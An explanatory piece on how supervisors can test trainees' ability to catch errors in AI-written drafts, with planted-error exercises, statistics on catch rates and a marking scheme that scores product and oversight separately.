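A supervisor can directly measure what share of errors a trainee catches only if the faults in the draft are already known. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) propose such a test for trainee doctors, who increasingly review notes that AI has written from a recorded consultation. After a simulated consultation, the trainee corrects a note containing omissions, inaccuracies and invented details. The supervisor records which types of error the trainee finds and whether the corrections are right. The trainee also estimates how well the review went, so the supervisor can see whether the trainee's confidence is justified.

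A harder version tests whether the trainee can judge if a note is fit for purpose. Every fact in the note is right, but it prioritises the wrong things, and the trainee has to reorganise it and explain why. Raka and colleagues say their framework still needs testing.

Somebody has to write the faulty draft and an answer key, and replace both once trainees start sharing the answers. The draft also needs plenty of sound passages, so that false alarms can be counted too. A trainee who catches seven of ten errors in one exercise could plausibly have a true catch rate from about 35% to 93%, so the supervisor needs several exercises before ranking anyone.

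Trainees can cheat by giving the draft to another AI. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of 100 planted errors, which would be a good score for many human reviewers. The exercise should therefore be supervised if it is meant to measure the trainee alone.

People also search harder when they know there is an error to find. EduPanel's reviewers, who knew only that the AI could be wrong, caught 44% of the planted errors. A tired trainee might do worse in routine work than in a formal exercise. To find out, a supervisor could plant an error in a routine assignment, but should tell trainees in advance that this sometimes happens and make sure the faulty version never reaches a client.

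### A short marking scheme

Each kind of evidence misses something, and *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (2026) treats none of its sources as sufficient alone, so the scheme below combines several. It follows the principle in *Assessment Design in the GenAI Era* (2026) that students should earn credit for using AI openly, making reasoned revisions and judging the output, but not for merely obtaining a plausible answer. Nobody has tested the suggested weights.

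| Product (10 marks) | Oversight (10 marks) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: facts, reasoning and sources are right (4) | Checking: the log names the important claims, including accepted ones, and where the trainee checked them (3) |
| Fitness: the work suits this client, reader and purpose (3) | Decisions: the trainee gives specific reasons for accepting, editing, re-prompting or rejecting (2) |
| Completeness: nothing important is missing (2) | Explanation: the trainee can say, without AI, how a changed fact would affect the work (3) |
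| Organisation and style (1) | Error-finding: the trainee catches faults in recent supervised exercises without flagging much sound text (2) |

The supervisor should mark the memo before opening the log, so that an impressive log doesn't make the memo look better. She should then repeat the checks on one or two claims from the log. Trainees get no marks for the number of edits they make, so a trainee who verifies a sound draft and leaves it alone can still get full marks. Half of the oversight marks depend on what the trainee does in person, where an account written by an AI is no help.

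The scores for product and oversight should stay separate. A trainee with 9 for the product and 3 for oversight has the same total as one with 4 and 8, but the two trainees need different help. The first has handed in a good memo that he may not be able to defend, so his supervisor should keep checking his work closely and have him practise on faulty drafts. The second knows how to check a draft and needs to learn how to write a better memo.
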